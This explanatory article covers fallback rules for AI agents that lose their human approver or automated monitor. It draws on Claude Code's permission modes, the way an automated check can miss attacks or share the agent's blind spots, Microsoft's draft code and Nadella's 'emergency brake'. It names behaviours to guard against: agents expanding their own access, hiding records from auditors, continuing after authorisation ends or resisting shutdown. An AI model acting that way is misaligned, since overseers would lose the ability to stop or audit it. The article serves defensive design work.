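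For unattended work, one mode allows only tools that the user approved in advance, much as a wind farm can give a drone permission before it departs. Another mode skips nearly all checks and, according to the documentation, is only for isolated computers. Even in this mode, a few actions still need a person's approval, and the software denies them when nobody is there to respond.

Auto mode replaces most prompts with the automated check. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, the agent starts in Manual mode. It also returns to manual approval if it can't make progress after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This order of fallbacks is sensible because a person takes over when the automated check is unavailable, and the agent waits if the person is unavailable too.

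But a large organisation could overload its people this way. Suppose 200 agents each send the automated check one request a minute. If the check fails and every request goes to a person who needs 15 seconds to answer, the organisation needs 50 people working at the same time. Fewer people would fall behind or start approving requests without reading them.

Too many approval prompts can also lead people to remove the supervision link. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips nearly all checks. A design that requires approval for every small step may therefore be less safe in practice than one that requires it only for a few important steps.

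At one stage the automated check ran on Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, so it could miss the same problems as the agent, much as the DART spacecraft's guidance and collision-avoidance functions relied on the same bad data. In a separate test, the check missed 7 per cent of synthetic attacks even after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

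### Microsoft's draft code and the emergency brake

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it develops. Under the draft, models must respect attempts to interrupt them, correct them or shut them down, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). They must not expand their own access, hide records of their actions from auditors or continue autonomous work after their authorisation expires. Companies that use the models can customise much of their behaviour but cannot override these requirements.

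Under the draft, a model also has to abandon a task that it cannot complete within the rules, because Microsoft would count any breach of the code as a failure, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*.

Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the code when it published the draft. It invited public comments for six weeks and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore shows only how Microsoft intends its models to behave. Even after training, a model might not always follow the code, so its users would still need a way to stop it that works without its cooperation.

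Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made that argument in October. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes him as writing that someone with authority should "always be able to pause or shut down" a model, even partway through a task. Companies should assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that an agent can send emails or update records before anyone notices a mistake. The emergency brake should not rely on the model to recognise its own error.

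Nadella also wants a separate model or mechanism to help verify high-impact actions and says a model should not be able to grant itself permissions, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026). Independent monitors on rockets and drones follow the same principle.

Ensuring that the brake always works is harder. A stop command sent over a network fails when the network does, and no one can send it if the only authorised person is asleep. Credentials that expire are only a rough backup. If they last 15 minutes, the agent moving customer records could process another 4,500 after its supervisors lose the ability to stop it. A brake also needs a defined effect. Pausing preserves the agent's place in the task and suits a suspected mistake, while shutting down and revoking credentials is better if someone may have taken control of the agent.

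### A fallback for each kind of action

An agent that loses its approver or its monitoring can apply different rules to different actions. The table lists suggested rules for the agent in the database example.

| Action | What to do when approval or monitoring is unavailable |
|---|---|
| Read files that the task covers | Continue for a limited time |
| Edit a working copy | Continue, and keep the earlier version |
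| Send an email to a customer | Save it as a draft |
| Delete the old database | Wait for a person |
| Change permissions or monitoring | Refuse, even when the link works; a person does this from another account |

A time limit alone works poorly for a fast agent, because the agent can do so much in a minute. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* represents the gradual loss of human control as a meter that rises with each action, by an amount the designer sets according to the action's risk. A company could use such a meter to limit what an agent does while out of contact. For example, if the limit were 10 points, and an edit to a working copy added 0.1 and a change to a shared file added 2, the agent could make 100 edits or five shared changes before it had to wait. Separate software would keep the count so the agent could not reset it.

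Testers can check these rules by cutting off the approver, the automated check and the monitoring one at a time, partway through a task. For each cut, they should count the actions the agent takes before it stops, then see whether either database is still complete.
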